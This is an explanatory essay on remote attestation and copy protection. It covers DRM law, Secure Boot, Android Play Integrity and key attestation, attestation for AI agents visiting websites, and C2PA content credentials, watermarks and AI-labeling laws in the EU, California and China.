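In 2003 the FCC adopted a narrower rule for digital television. It would have required receivers to check the signal for a code called the broadcast flag and prevent viewers from redistributing programs that carried it. Receivers would also have had to resist tampering by ordinary users, which software that anyone can modify could hardly do. Nine organizations representing libraries and consumers challenged the rule.

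The D.C. Circuit found in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005) that the FCC had cited no specific law that let it regulate a receiver after a broadcast had ended. The FCC had relied on its general authority over communications, which the court held did not extend to devices that were not sending or receiving at the time. The court struck down the broadcast flag requirement, which would have applied to equipment made from 1 July 2005 onwards, according to *Broadcast Flag Order vacated*, a post quoting the ruling. The judges did not decide whether the flag was good policy, so Congress could have restored it. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* describes a 2006 proposal to do so, which never became law.

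The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for doing so. It has exceptions, including one for making programs work together, and regulators consider further exemptions every three years. Apart from a rule about analog video recorders, it does not require manufacturers to build in any particular protection.

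### Copy protection by contract

The DMCA gave private contracts much of the force that the Hollings bill would have given to regulation. A product needs decryption keys to play protected films, and the owners of the protection system supply them only to companies that sign a license. The license requires the product to resist tampering by its user. A company that instead extracts keys from someone else's player risks breaking the law.

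Developers of open-source players cannot easily accept such terms, because users could read the keys in the code or change the program to save an unprotected copy. The first major case concerned DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Its defenders said people needed it to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. In 2000 a federal court in New York barred a hacker magazine from distributing it, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001.

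Streaming services also use contracts. Google's Widevine system, for example, sorts devices into security levels. At the highest level, L1, a trusted execution environment decrypts and processes the video, while at the lowest, L3, ordinary software does both. Services often reserve their highest resolutions for L1, so a customer with an L3 device may pay the same subscription price for a worse image.

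In September 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, approved Encrypted Media Extensions. The standard gives web pages a common way to communicate with a decryption module, but leaves the commercial modules closed. EFF resigned from the consortium in protest. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, had already reluctantly agreed to support it, fearing that users would leave if they could not watch films.

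Open-source players and browsers survived, but not on equal terms with closed ones. VLC, a popular player, handles unprotected video freely and plays DVDs with a separate library that breaks their encryption. Firefox remains open source but downloads Widevine, Google's closed module, to play protected video. Small developers have fewer options. In 2019 Google declined to license Widevine to Samuel Maddock, who was building an open-source browser for watching videos with friends.

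### Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs

Copy protection could shut out even people who accepted all its restrictions. Ultra HD Blu-ray is the disc format for high-resolution films. Licensed software could play the discs only on PCs with SGX, a trusted execution environment in Intel processors that protected the disc keys, so it could not play them on PCs with AMD processors. Owners also needed a compatible drive and display.

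Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with its sixth-generation Core processors. It dropped SGX from the Core line after the tenth generation but kept it in server processors. Licensed disc playback required SGX and at least a seventh-generation processor, so customers who moved to a newer PC without SGX could no longer play discs they owned with software they had paid for. CyberLink, which made the main licensed player, told customers who still wanted to play discs to stay on their older processors and not move to Windows 11.

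No court or regulator had decided this, and the customers had broken no rule. The requirement shut out some honest customers, but people willing to ignore the DMCA could still copy the same discs with programs that bypass the protection and don't need SGX.

### Microsoft's signature on Linux

Linux remained usable on PCs, but partly by depending on Microsoft, a competitor. From 2012 Microsoft required new Windows 8 PCs to have Secure Boot switched on, so most would start only software that Microsoft or the manufacturer had approved. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) distinguishes between using such technology for "lockdown", where the vendor chooses the trusted keys, and for "certainty", where the owner chooses them and the machine checks the software on the owner's behalf.

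Microsoft's rules for Windows 8 required manufacturers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn Secure Boot off or install their own keys, but prohibited turning it off on tablets with ARM processors. From Windows 10 on, manufacturers of ordinary PCs could decide whether to let owners turn it off.

Most people who install Linux never need to change the Secure Boot settings. Linux developers wrote a small program called shim, which Microsoft signs after volunteers from the Linux community review it. The PC checks Microsoft's signature on shim. Shim contains the key of a Linux distribution, such as Fedora or Ubuntu, and uses it to check the next program, so Microsoft doesn't have to approve each new kernel. Owners can also add their own key through shim and sign kernels they have modified.

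This allowlist works in practice for a large family of changing software. A few dozen organizations sign for everyone else, and individuals can still opt out. But Microsoft can alter the terms. Since 2022, some laptops have shipped with its certificate for third-party software disabled, so the owner must change a firmware setting before Linux will start. In August 2024, a Windows security update stopped Linux from starting on some PCs that had both Windows and Linux installed.

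The certificate Microsoft had used to sign shim expired in June 2026. Older copies kept working because PC firmware generally ignores the expiry date. Microsoft signs new copies with a replacement certificate issued in 2023. A PC that trusts only the old certificate rejects these copies until an update adds the new one, and manufacturers eventually stop updating old PCs. A new PC that trusts only the replacement will reject old installation disks. Owners can avoid both problems by turning off Secure Boot, if the manufacturer allows it.

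### How the early predictions turned out

Palladium never appeared in the form Microsoft had planned, which is the main reason the consequences of turning trusted computing off did not become "simply intolerable" by 2008, as Anderson had suggested they might. In May 2004, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for it. The article quoted Mario Juarez, a Microsoft product manager. eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004) then quoted him as saying that the project was "alive and kicking".

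In April 2005, BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005) said the first pieces of Palladium were still expected in the next version of Windows. Two weeks later, Engadget's *Microsoft scaling back Palladium in Longhorn* (2005) reported that little would remain except Secure Startup, which became BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. Doing without a TPM has become harder since 2021 because Windows 11 officially requires one.

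Schoen's fear that websites would demand attestations did not come true on PCs either. PCs vary enormously, few vendors published the measurements a verifier would need, and early chips such as IBM's lacked the records to prove they were genuine. Phones are more uniform, and by 2022 Stallman could cite banking apps that would not run on a modified version of Android. Games also moved in the direction Schoen had described. Since 2021 the multiplayer game *Valorant* has required a TPM and Secure Boot on Windows 11 to prevent cheating.

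Document lock-in mostly did not happen. Microsoft published its Office formats, and other programs can read them. Anderson had expected enforcement of European competition law to come too late, but a 2004 European Commission ruling eventually obliged Microsoft to give Samba's developers the documentation they needed. Some companies restrict their internal files, as Anderson also foresaw, but outsiders can still choose their own software.

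The critics were right that companies would delete things from customers' devices, but companies did not need attestation to do it. In 2009 Amazon remotely removed copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its Kindle readers after discovering that the seller had no rights to the book. Amazon could do this because it controlled the device's software and the customer's account.

Anderson correctly predicted that film studios would insist on approved players, but he was wrong about the hardware. Stallman wrote in 2015 that the TPM had been "a total failure" for this purpose. Studios turned to trusted execution environments and closed decryption modules, which one company could control from end to end. Stallman's prediction that someone would always release unprotected copies has also been correct so far.

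Free operating systems remained available on PCs, although Stallman had feared they might disappear. By 2015 he considered the TPM harmless, but found that many phones, cars and televisions prevented owners from changing the software. He withdrew his assessment of the TPM in 2022 because TPM 2.0 properly supports remote attestation.

Anderson correctly saw that a free software license can guarantee everyone the right to change a program but cannot make anyone else's server accept the changed version. The license on an open-weight model has the same limit. He also predicted that programmers would lose interest in writing free software once companies could demand a certificate for every modified copy, but they did not, and Linux now runs on most of the world's servers.

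## Attestation on phones and websites

Banks, game developers, car makers and governments now require attestations from phones through their apps. Modern phones leave the factory with the necessary keys, and few owners replace the operating system, so a service can require attestation without losing many customers.

The service's own server has to decide whether to accept a request. *App Shield* (Almog, 2026), a product announcement from a company that sells app-building tools, explains that anyone who controls a phone can remove a check that runs only on the phone. The app therefore obtains a signed proof and sends it to the server, which can refuse requests without one. Android offers two ways to obtain this proof, which differ in who decides whether the operating system is acceptable.

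### Android key attestation

In hardware key attestation, an app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a key pair. The hardware issues a certificate for the new key, and the certificate also describes the state of the phone. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* sets out how to check it:

1. The app sends the chain of certificates to a server, because a compromised phone could fake the result of a check it ran on itself.
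2. The server checks the chain back to a root it trusts, normally Google's.
3. It looks up every certificate on Google's public list of revoked keys.
4. It reads the phone's description from the certificate nearest the root that contains one. An attacker can add certificates with false descriptions at the other end of the chain.
5. It compares the description with what the app's maker requires.

In the last step, the app's maker decides which operating systems to accept. The description includes a fingerprint of the key that verified the operating system at startup. It also shows whether that key belongs to the phone's manufacturer ("Verified") or was installed by the owner ("SelfSigned"). An update signed with the same key leaves the fingerprint unchanged, so the app's maker doesn't have to approve each new version. A separate field gives the date of the latest security patch.

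The app's maker has less choice about hardware. A manufacturer outside Google's program can create its own root, but Google knows of none that has done so. Google maintains the list of revoked keys. Someone who extracts a signing key from one phone can use it to fake proofs. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it. Phones that launch with Android 16 don't use factory-installed keys, which were the ones that leaked.

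### Play Integrity and App Attest

Google's Play Integrity service does most of this work for the app's maker. The app asks Google Play for a verdict, Google assesses the phone and returns a token, and the app passes the token to its own server. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the token can show whether the user got the app from Google Play, whether anyone has altered the app, and whether the phone is a genuine, certified Android device. Google (2025) presents the service as a defense against tampering, unauthorized access and risky devices. The app's maker chooses which verdicts to require but does not control which systems Google certifies.

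Google has tightened the verdicts on devices running Android 13 or later. Every verdict on these devices now depends on signals from the hardware, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* adds that since May 2025 the "strong" verdict has also required a security update released within the past year.

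Apple's App Attest works similarly. The iPhone creates a key in its protected hardware, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. Apple alone decides what counts as genuine, but this excludes fewer people than Google's decision does because iPhone owners cannot install another operating system.

Mac owners have more freedom over their software, and App Attest is coming to the Mac with macOS 27. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Simon Støvring, who welcomes it as a way to protect the servers behind an app's "intelligence" and sharing features. These servers cost money to run, so developers have good reason to reject requests that don't come from the real app.

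### One phone, two answers

GrapheneOS is a version of Android designed for privacy and security, and it doesn't come with Google's apps. A guide for app developers from GrapheneOS includes a signed list of fingerprints for 20 models of Google's Pixel phones and for the Pixel Tablet. A bank that wanted to accept the system could copy those fingerprints into its server's allowlist. Suppose a customer of that bank runs GrapheneOS on a Pixel 9:

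| | Key attestation | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank's server receives | Certificates from the phone's hardware | A token from Google |
| What they show about the system | State "SelfSigned", with a fingerprint starting 9e6a8f3e | No "device integrity" verdict, because Google has not certified GrapheneOS |
| Who writes the list of acceptable systems | The bank | Google |
| Result | The bank accepts the phone | A bank that requires the verdict refuses the phone |

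The phone, its software and its owner are the same in both columns. The bank could keep Play Integrity and accept a phone that passes either check, as the guide suggests for phones with faulty hardware attestation.

The bank would have to decide whether to trust GrapheneOS and keep its list up to date as the project regularly adds support for new phones. Developers of other alternative systems could then ask for the same treatment. A bank may therefore leave the decision to Google because it's easier, without meaning to exclude anyone.

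GrapheneOS argues that the exclusion has nothing to do with security. According to CyberInsider, it complains that Play Integrity accepts old certified phones that may no longer receive patches. Apps can avoid much of this problem by requiring the strong verdict, at least on Android 13 and later. But neither verdict depends on whether an uncertified system is secure, so a well-maintained alternative fails along with a carelessly modified phone. GrapheneOS is right that this protects Google's position, whatever Google intended.

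The exclusions affect ordinary services. In 2026 Volkswagen's app stopped letting GrapheneOS users control their cars, according to *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), a page on the volunteer-edited Consumer Rights Wiki. Volkswagen's support staff wrote that the app relied on "certified Android standards" and did not support modified systems.

Google Wallet also blocks contactless payments on GrapheneOS. As Keverenge reported in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (2026), users in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America have other payment apps that work. There are few such apps in North America, where about 35% of GrapheneOS users live.

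### Government apps in Europe

Government apps are harder to avoid than banking apps, because a customer can switch banks. The European Union is developing a digital identity wallet and an app that lets people prove they are old enough to use a website without revealing their name or birth date. Both projects have planned to use Google's and Apple's checks.

Germany's wallet guidelines are the most explicit. Version 0.8.0, published by the interior ministry (BMI), requires the strong Play Integrity verdict on Android 13 and later, and the ordinary device verdict on Android 9 to 12. No GrapheneOS phone can currently meet either requirement. Consumer Rights Wiki reports that in February 2025 users asked the developers of the EU's own Android wallet app to drop Play Integrity because it shut out alternative operating systems and older phones.

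The age-verification project's public documentation also listed Play Integrity and App Attest. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a request on the project's code repository, urged the developers to abandon the plan, arguing that it would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. A maintainer later confirmed that the design requires keys held in protected hardware, according to an article by Bobby Borisov that Tsai quotes.

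The developers need some way to protect the keys, because otherwise one adult could copy a proof of age and give it to thousands of children. But a server can confirm that a key is in protected hardware without checking whether Google has certified the operating system, so protecting the keys does not by itself require Play Integrity.

EU law does not require Google's check. The regulation behind the wallet makes wallet use voluntary and prohibits services from disadvantaging people who don't use it, so someone whose phone fails the check should still have another way to identify themselves. The age app is a model that national governments can adapt, and they could choose a different check. But if websites had to verify ages and accepted only an app that required Google's check, the developers' technical choice would have much the same effect as an attestation mandate.

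### Unified Attestation

In March 2026 three European phone sellers, Volla, Murena and iodé, offered an alternative. Murena and iodé sell phones with their own versions of Android. The three companies' open-source project, Unified Attestation, would let banking and government apps recognize phones that Google has not certified. It uses Android's hardware key attestation and a shared service that tells apps which operating systems to accept.

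PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GrapheneOS called on app developers to boycott Unified Attestation. GrapheneOS (2026) argued that the project has the same fault as Play Integrity, because companies that sell phones would again approve their own products and could exclude a competitor's. It also accused the three companies of failing to keep up with security patches and said it was considering legal action against Google and Unified Attestation.

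GrapheneOS competes with these companies, so its judgement of their security is not impartial. But its objection to the structure is sound, because it would apply even if all three companies patched their phones perfectly. An app that used the shared service would depend on the decisions of the service's owners, just as an app that uses Play Integrity depends on Google's.

GrapheneOS proposes that neutral organizations test phones and systems and publish signed lists of those they approve. Each app could combine several lists and check phones itself, so no organization would have to answer a query every time someone opened a banking app, and none could cut off a phone at will. Somebody would still need to pay for the testing, and banks would need to trust the results. Unified Attestation would be easier for a bank to use, because the bank would only have to consult one service.

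### From apps to websites

Google first tried to bring attestation to web browsers in 2023, with a proposal called Web Environment Integrity. A web page would request a proof from the browser, the browser would get a signed one from an attester such as Google Play, and the page would send it to the website's server. The proposal's stated purposes included detecting fake accounts, cheating in online games and bots that click on advertisements.

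Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argued that websites would end up open only to approved software. Mozilla, Brave and EFF also objected. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, published by EFF, explains the group's fear that a site could refuse visitors until they turned off their ad blockers or the add-ons some people need to read a page safely.

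Google's engineers had said they did not aim to interfere with browser extensions. They had also considered making browsers withhold the proof from a small share of visits at random. A site that refused everyone without a proof would then lose some ordinary customers, so it would have to use attestation for statistics rather than to control access. Google did not commit to this safeguard, and it abandoned the proposal in November 2023.

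Apple had already introduced a less conspicuous version in 2022. Its devices can give websites a token showing that Apple vouches for the device, without identifying it. Visitors without a token usually see a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots.

Google returned to device checks through reCAPTCHA, its CAPTCHA service. On 22 April 2026 it launched Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which includes reCAPTCHA and a new challenge called mobile verification. When the system detects possible fraud, a website can display a QR code for the visitor to scan with a phone. In Google's announcement, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) writes that the challenge brings a human into the process and should make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile.

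An Android phone needs Google Play Services, Google's closed background software, to complete the challenge. PiunikaWeb (2026) found that Google's support page was listing this requirement in October 2025, well before the launch. The requirement also affects computer users, because someone browsing on a Linux laptop still needs an acceptable phone to scan the code.

GrapheneOS objected in May 2026 that Google could use its control of reCAPTCHA to require a certified Android phone or an iPhone for much of the web. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) noted on 10 May that neither Google nor Apple had responded publicly.

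The challenge does not yet have that effect. On its support page, Google calls mobile verification experimental and offers picture and audio tests to anyone who cannot complete it. The page lists a version of Play Services as a requirement, but not a certified phone, and GrapheneOS users can choose to install Play Services as an ordinary app. Google is also testing a check that has visitors wave at a webcam, as McNeal reported in *Google wants you to prove you're human* (2026).

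The storage company MEGA has warned that Google may eventually remove the alternatives, CyberInsider reports. Google has announced no such plan. But some AI systems can solve picture puzzles, so the concern that led Google to introduce the QR code also gives websites a reason to stop offering the puzzles.

A scan also shows only that someone or something used an acceptable phone. A criminal group can buy many cheap certified phones and spread the cost over many fraudulent purchases, while an honest person with an unsupported phone cannot pass.

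### AI agents as visitors

Fraud Defense is also meant to manage AI agents, which are programs that use a model to do tasks such as shopping for a person. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* describe a July 2026 dashboard that separates "verified" agents from "suspected" ones. Websites can also set rules based on a bot's verified identity. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a verified agent that may look up products freely but faces stricter rules when it tries to pay.

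An agent can prove its identity with an emerging standard called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a public key online, and the agent signs each request to a website with the matching private key. ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal blog, reports that Visa's and Mastercard's payment schemes for agents build on this standard. Google also supports SPIFFE, a standard that organizations use to give their own programs short-lived identities.

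Neither standard requires particular hardware, system software or AI models. A Web Bot Auth signature shows only who holds the key. An organization using SPIFFE can choose to check a machine's TPM before issuing an identity, but that policy applies only to its own machines. Someone running an open-weight model on a home computer could therefore create a key and sign requests just as a large AI company does.

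The website would still have to decide whether to trust an unknown signer. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, asks the operators of "signed agents" to apply for recognition. A critic quoted by Tsai describes the result as an allowlist for the open web. A company with millions of users can expect websites to recognize its agent, but a person running one agent at home lacks that bargaining power. That person might have to switch to a commercial service to get the same access, even if the open model were just as capable and well behaved.

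Services that use Play Integrity or App Attest are stricter. Suppose someone writes a program in which an open-weight model charges their car when electricity is cheap. If the car maker's server accepts only requests from its attested app, it will reject the program. It would also reject an agent from a closed-model company, but that company could negotiate access. An agent could instead operate the genuine app on a certified phone, although Play Integrity has an optional verdict that warns when another app may be controlling the screen.

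With mobile verification, the computer running the agent does not have to attest. If an agent on a laptop triggers the QR code, the laptop's owner can scan it with an acceptable phone and let the agent continue. Google learns nothing about the model on the laptop from checking the phone.

These consequences for agents run at home are inferences from how the systems work. The refusals reported so far concern phones and their operating systems, not open-weight models. If services start refusing these agents, the most likely cause at present is that the owner lacks a recognized key, an official app or an acceptable phone, and changing the model would not help.

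## Attestation of where images, video and text came from

An attestation can also be attached to a file. A bank's server checks a phone when the app connects, but a photograph is shared among people who have no connection to the phone that took it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, therefore publishes a standard for attaching signed histories, called content credentials, to images, video, audio and documents. Camera makers use these credentials to show that a picture came from a camera, and AI companies use them to show that a picture was made by a model.

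### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a reporter photographs a flooded street with a Pixel 10 phone. The phone creates a pair of keys in its security chip and sends Google's certificate authority a request to certify the public key. As Google (2025) explains, the request includes an Android key attestation, the same hardware proof that banking apps can use. The authority checks that a genuine copy of the camera app is running on a secure device, then issues the certificate without learning who the user is.

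The app then records statements about the picture, such as which device took it and when, along with a hash of the image. The C2PA specification, *Content Credentials*, calls these statements assertions. The app combines them into a claim, signs it and stores the bundle, called a manifest, with the image.

Each key signs only one photograph. If the phone reused a key, anyone could link the reporter's published pictures to one posted anonymously. The file also needs a trusted timestamp so that, after the certificate expires, a reader can tell that the photograph was signed before then. Phones normally get timestamps from an online service, but the Pixel 10 has a protected clock and can make its own offline.

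At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture, so it no longer matches the signed hash. An editing program that supports the standard adds a second manifest and signs it with its own key. This manifest covers the new version and refers to the original as an "ingredient". A reader who has the original's data can check both steps, but without that data the reader learns only that the editing program checked the original, as C2PA's *FAQs* explain.

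Once the picture is on the newspaper's website, a reader's software can recompute the hash, check the signatures and time-stamps, and follow the certificates back to a list of trusted authorities. The reader never sees the phone's attestation. Google's certificate authority acts as the verifier, and its certificate works like the passport in the passport model of attestation.

A valid result shows that an approved program signed this exact file, but not that the street was flooded, because the reporter could have photographed a screen displaying an AI-generated flood. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture it had not taken, because its multiple-exposure mode accepted an unsigned image from another camera. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* attributes the problem to a key management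 failure, but the photographer's method did not require a stolen key.

### The trust list and its two levels

Anyone may use the C2PA standard without paying a license fee, and anyone can create a key and sign a manifest. But readers' software will treat the signer as known only if the signer's certificate traces back to a certificate authority on the C2PA trust list. Those authorities may issue certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance program. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, an earlier, temporary list has been frozen since 1 January 2026.

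A company that applies to the program signs a legal agreement and documents how its product creates and protects keys. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) notes that applicants in the first phase vouched for their own compliance, because audits would have been complex and delayed the launch.

The program has two assurance levels, and only Level 2 requires hardware-backed proof. At Level 1, a product can keep its signing key in ordinary software, which suits editing programs and AI services. Level 2 suits cameras and phones, whose keys stay in dedicated hardware, according to *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions* by SSL.com, which sells the certificates. Each certificate lists the level, so a reader's software can tell the two apart. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* adds that a copy of a product may receive a lower level than the product's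 maximum.

These rules suit an AI company that runs its model on its own servers, because it can keep the signing key there. An open-source image generator that people run at home cannot include a shared key, since any user could copy it and sign anything. Each copy could create its own key, but a certificate authority would need some reason to believe the user had not altered the program. Developers could still sign with a certificate they made themselves. The signature would validate but the signer would appear as unknown, according to *The C2PA standard* on imgkey, an anonymous website.

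### Signed metadata and watermarks

Content credentials are metadata that accompany a picture without being part of it. They can give a detailed history, and any alteration breaks their signature. But they are easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot or a messaging app saves a fresh copy of the image. Once they are gone, nothing in the picture shows that it ever had them.

A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels. It can survive a screenshot or compression, but heavy editing may destroy it, and passing the image through another AI model can often remove it. Detection is statistical, and a positive result usually means that a particular company's system probably made or altered the content. Someone who learns to imitate the watermark can also add it to a real photograph to make people think the photograph is fake.

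Plain text has nowhere to keep metadata, so companies that want to mark it have to influence the choice of words. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program running the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before choosing each token, a word or part of a word. It then favors green tokens. With an even split, a detector that has the key counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens and computes

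z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million passages. Short texts are hard to mark because the same proportion of green tokens gives a lower z. If 14 of 20 are green, z is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked passages would score at least as high.

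The two methods can support each other. If someone strips a credential from a file, an identifier in the watermark can let software find a copy stored elsewhere. C2PA calls this combination a durable credential.

### What the laws require

The European Union, California and China all have labeling rules.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative systems | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
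| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organizations and professionals using AI | Label deepfakes and some text on public matters | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
| Same | Large online platforms | Show users provenance data and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
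| Same | Sites offering models for download | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| Same | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed hidden disclosures by default in new devices | 1 January 2028 |
| China's labeling measures | AI services and online platforms | Add visible labels and labels in metadata | 1 September 2025 |

All of these are disclosure duties. None requires a device to attest to its hardware or software.

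The EU rules come closest to remote attestation through their voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version of June 2026 usually requires at least two layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and they must make their watermark detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027. A provider can sign the metadata with a key on an ordinary server, so the signed metadata does not amount to remote attestation.

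EU law treats a model differently from a finished system. According to the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, the developer of an open-source system, such as a complete image-making app, must mark its output like the developer of any other system. The developer of an open-source model published as a component has no such duty, although the Commission encourages them to build marking in. A company that retrains an existing system and offers it under its own name becomes responsible for marking the new system's output. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the law.

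JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the code called for marks encoded in the weights of open models during training. The final code only encourages marking at the level of the model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The European Commission reports that 103 organizations had signed the section for providers by 18 November 2026, including Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral, which all publish open-weight models. Hugging Face and Stability AI were not on the list, but companies can comply with the law without signing.

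California's Act applies to large providers whether or not they publish their weights. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers that license their systems must require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. A provider that discovers a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

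This duty is poorly suited to open-weight models. Their developers rarely know who has modified a copy, and some publish under the Apache 2.0 license, whose copyright permissions are irrevocable. A developer bound by the California Act would probably need a different license. Revoking that license would still leave the model on people's computers, though public prosecutors could ask a court to order the licensee to stop using it.

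The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for platforms and device makers. New cameras and phones will have to record the manufacturer, the device and the time by default, but only as far as is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted standards. A manufacturer could meet this duty with C2PA at Level 2, but the Act does not require hardware-backed proof.

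China's measures require AI services to attach visible labels and metadata naming the provider. Platforms must read that metadata and tell viewers when it shows that content is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only technical traces, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The measures also prohibit maliciously deleting or forging labels.

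### What a model repository would have to check

From January 2027, California's hosting rule will cover websites that let residents download a generative system's code or weights. An earlier version of the bill would have covered any site that made such a system available for use. It would also have banned tools designed mainly to remove hidden disclosures. The final law includes neither provision, which leaves the hosting rule focused on repositories such as Hugging Face.

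If someone uploads a retrained image model to Hugging Face, the company would first have to decide whether the rule covers it, and the text allows two readings. The definition of a generative system has no size threshold, so the rule might apply to every image, video and audio model on the site. This is the reading in LexBlog's summary. But the disclosures are compulsory only for providers with more than 1 million monthly users, so the rule might cover only those providers' systems. The number of users is also hard to establish for an open model, because a download count does not show how many people use the copies.

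Hugging Face would then need to find out whether the model marks its output. Inspecting the weights would usually not be enough, because the program that runs the model normally adds the metadata and often the watermark. The company would have to generate some pictures using the model and its accompanying code, look for the required disclosure, and check that users can add a visible label. The result would apply only to that combination of model and program. If another uploader converted the weights for a different program, the marks could disappear even though the model's behavior had hardly changed.

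Testing every upload this way would be a huge task for a site with more than three million models, although only some of them generate images, video or audio. Hugging Face may not have to try, because of the word "knowingly". It could ask uploaders to declare that their systems add the disclosures, and could remove a model when someone shows that it does not. The Act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a new violation for providers, large platforms and device makers, but that clause does not list hosting sites.

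### What a user at home can leave out

Someone who runs a modified copy of an open-weight model at home can leave out every marker of origin. The first public release of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, came with a script that put an invisible watermark in every picture, but users could delete the line that added it. Hugging Face's Diffusers library has a setting that turns off the watermark for a later version of the model. Text watermarks are just as easy to omit, because the program that chooses the tokens adds them, and the user can change that program.

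Developers can make removal harder by training the watermark into the model. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez and colleagues adjusted the part of an image model that produces the final pixels so that every picture contained a hidden signature. A year later, in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu and colleagues removed the signature by fine-tuning the same part of the model. Fine-tuning takes more skill than deleting a line of code, but one person can do it and publish the resulting model for everyone else.

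The law often permits the omission too. Article 50's labeling duty does not apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the Commission gives the example of someone sharing deepfakes they made on social media. That exemption does not cover providers, so a person who distributes a modified system may still have to make it mark its output. California's main duties apply to large providers and licensees, not to individuals making pictures for personal use. Laws against fraud, defamation and abusive images still apply in both the EU and California.

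### How often labels reach viewers

Even when a company marks its output as AI-generated, platforms may not tell viewers. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its content credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in the description. In a larger test reported the same month by Indicator, a publication on digital deception, five platforms correctly labeled about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

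These tests measured what viewers could see, which is a stricter standard than whether the credential survived in the file. A platform can keep a credential without displaying it, or it can read the credential, discard it and show its own label. Both tests predate California's rule for platforms, so the figures may improve in 2027.

Many image generators did not mark their output at all. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used systems and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 18%. The EU's marking duty did not yet apply, so these figures reflect voluntary practice.

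### Whether unsigned pictures will become suspect

SSL.com tells potential customers that content without credentials "will be presumed to be untrustworthy". The company profits when people believe this, but there are other reasons for concern. Google says it wants to sort media by whether they have verifiable proof of how they were made, because people who see labels on some AI-generated pictures tend to assume that unlabeled ones are real. Labeling real pictures could instead lead people to assume that unlabeled ones are fake.

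A hypothetical example shows when that assumption would be reasonable. Of 1,000 pictures, 900 are genuine and 100 are fake, and none of the fakes has a camera's credential. If 10% of the genuine pictures reach viewers with their credentials intact, 810 genuine pictures and 100 fakes lack credentials. About 11% of the pictures without credentials are fake, barely more than the 10% in the whole collection. If 90% of the genuine pictures arrive with credentials, only 90 genuine pictures lack them, and fakes make up 53% of the pictures without credentials.

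Viewers could then reasonably distrust unsigned pictures, even though 90 photographers had done nothing wrong. Some might have old cameras or phones with unapproved operating systems, and others might have used a platform that stripped their credentials. Few credentials survive today, so viewers can infer very little from a missing one. California's rule for new cameras could change that over several years as people replace their devices.

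C2PA says in its FAQs that content credentials are not a form of copy protection, because they record a file's history without limiting what anyone can do with it. This is true of the standard itself, since an unsigned picture opens and prints like any other. Nor do any of the laws above let a platform treat a picture as fake merely because it has no credential. But C2PA does not address what newspapers or insurance companies might demand. If enough of them accepted only signed photographs, people who needed to submit evidence would have to buy an approved camera, even if no law required it.

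Honest users of open image models have less to lose from attestation requirements than photographers do. They do not need a certificate from a camera, and an "AI-generated" label is useful even from an unknown signer, since few people would falsely apply it to their own work. The main exception is someone who wants to discredit a real photograph, so a platform might still require a recognized signature before displaying the label.

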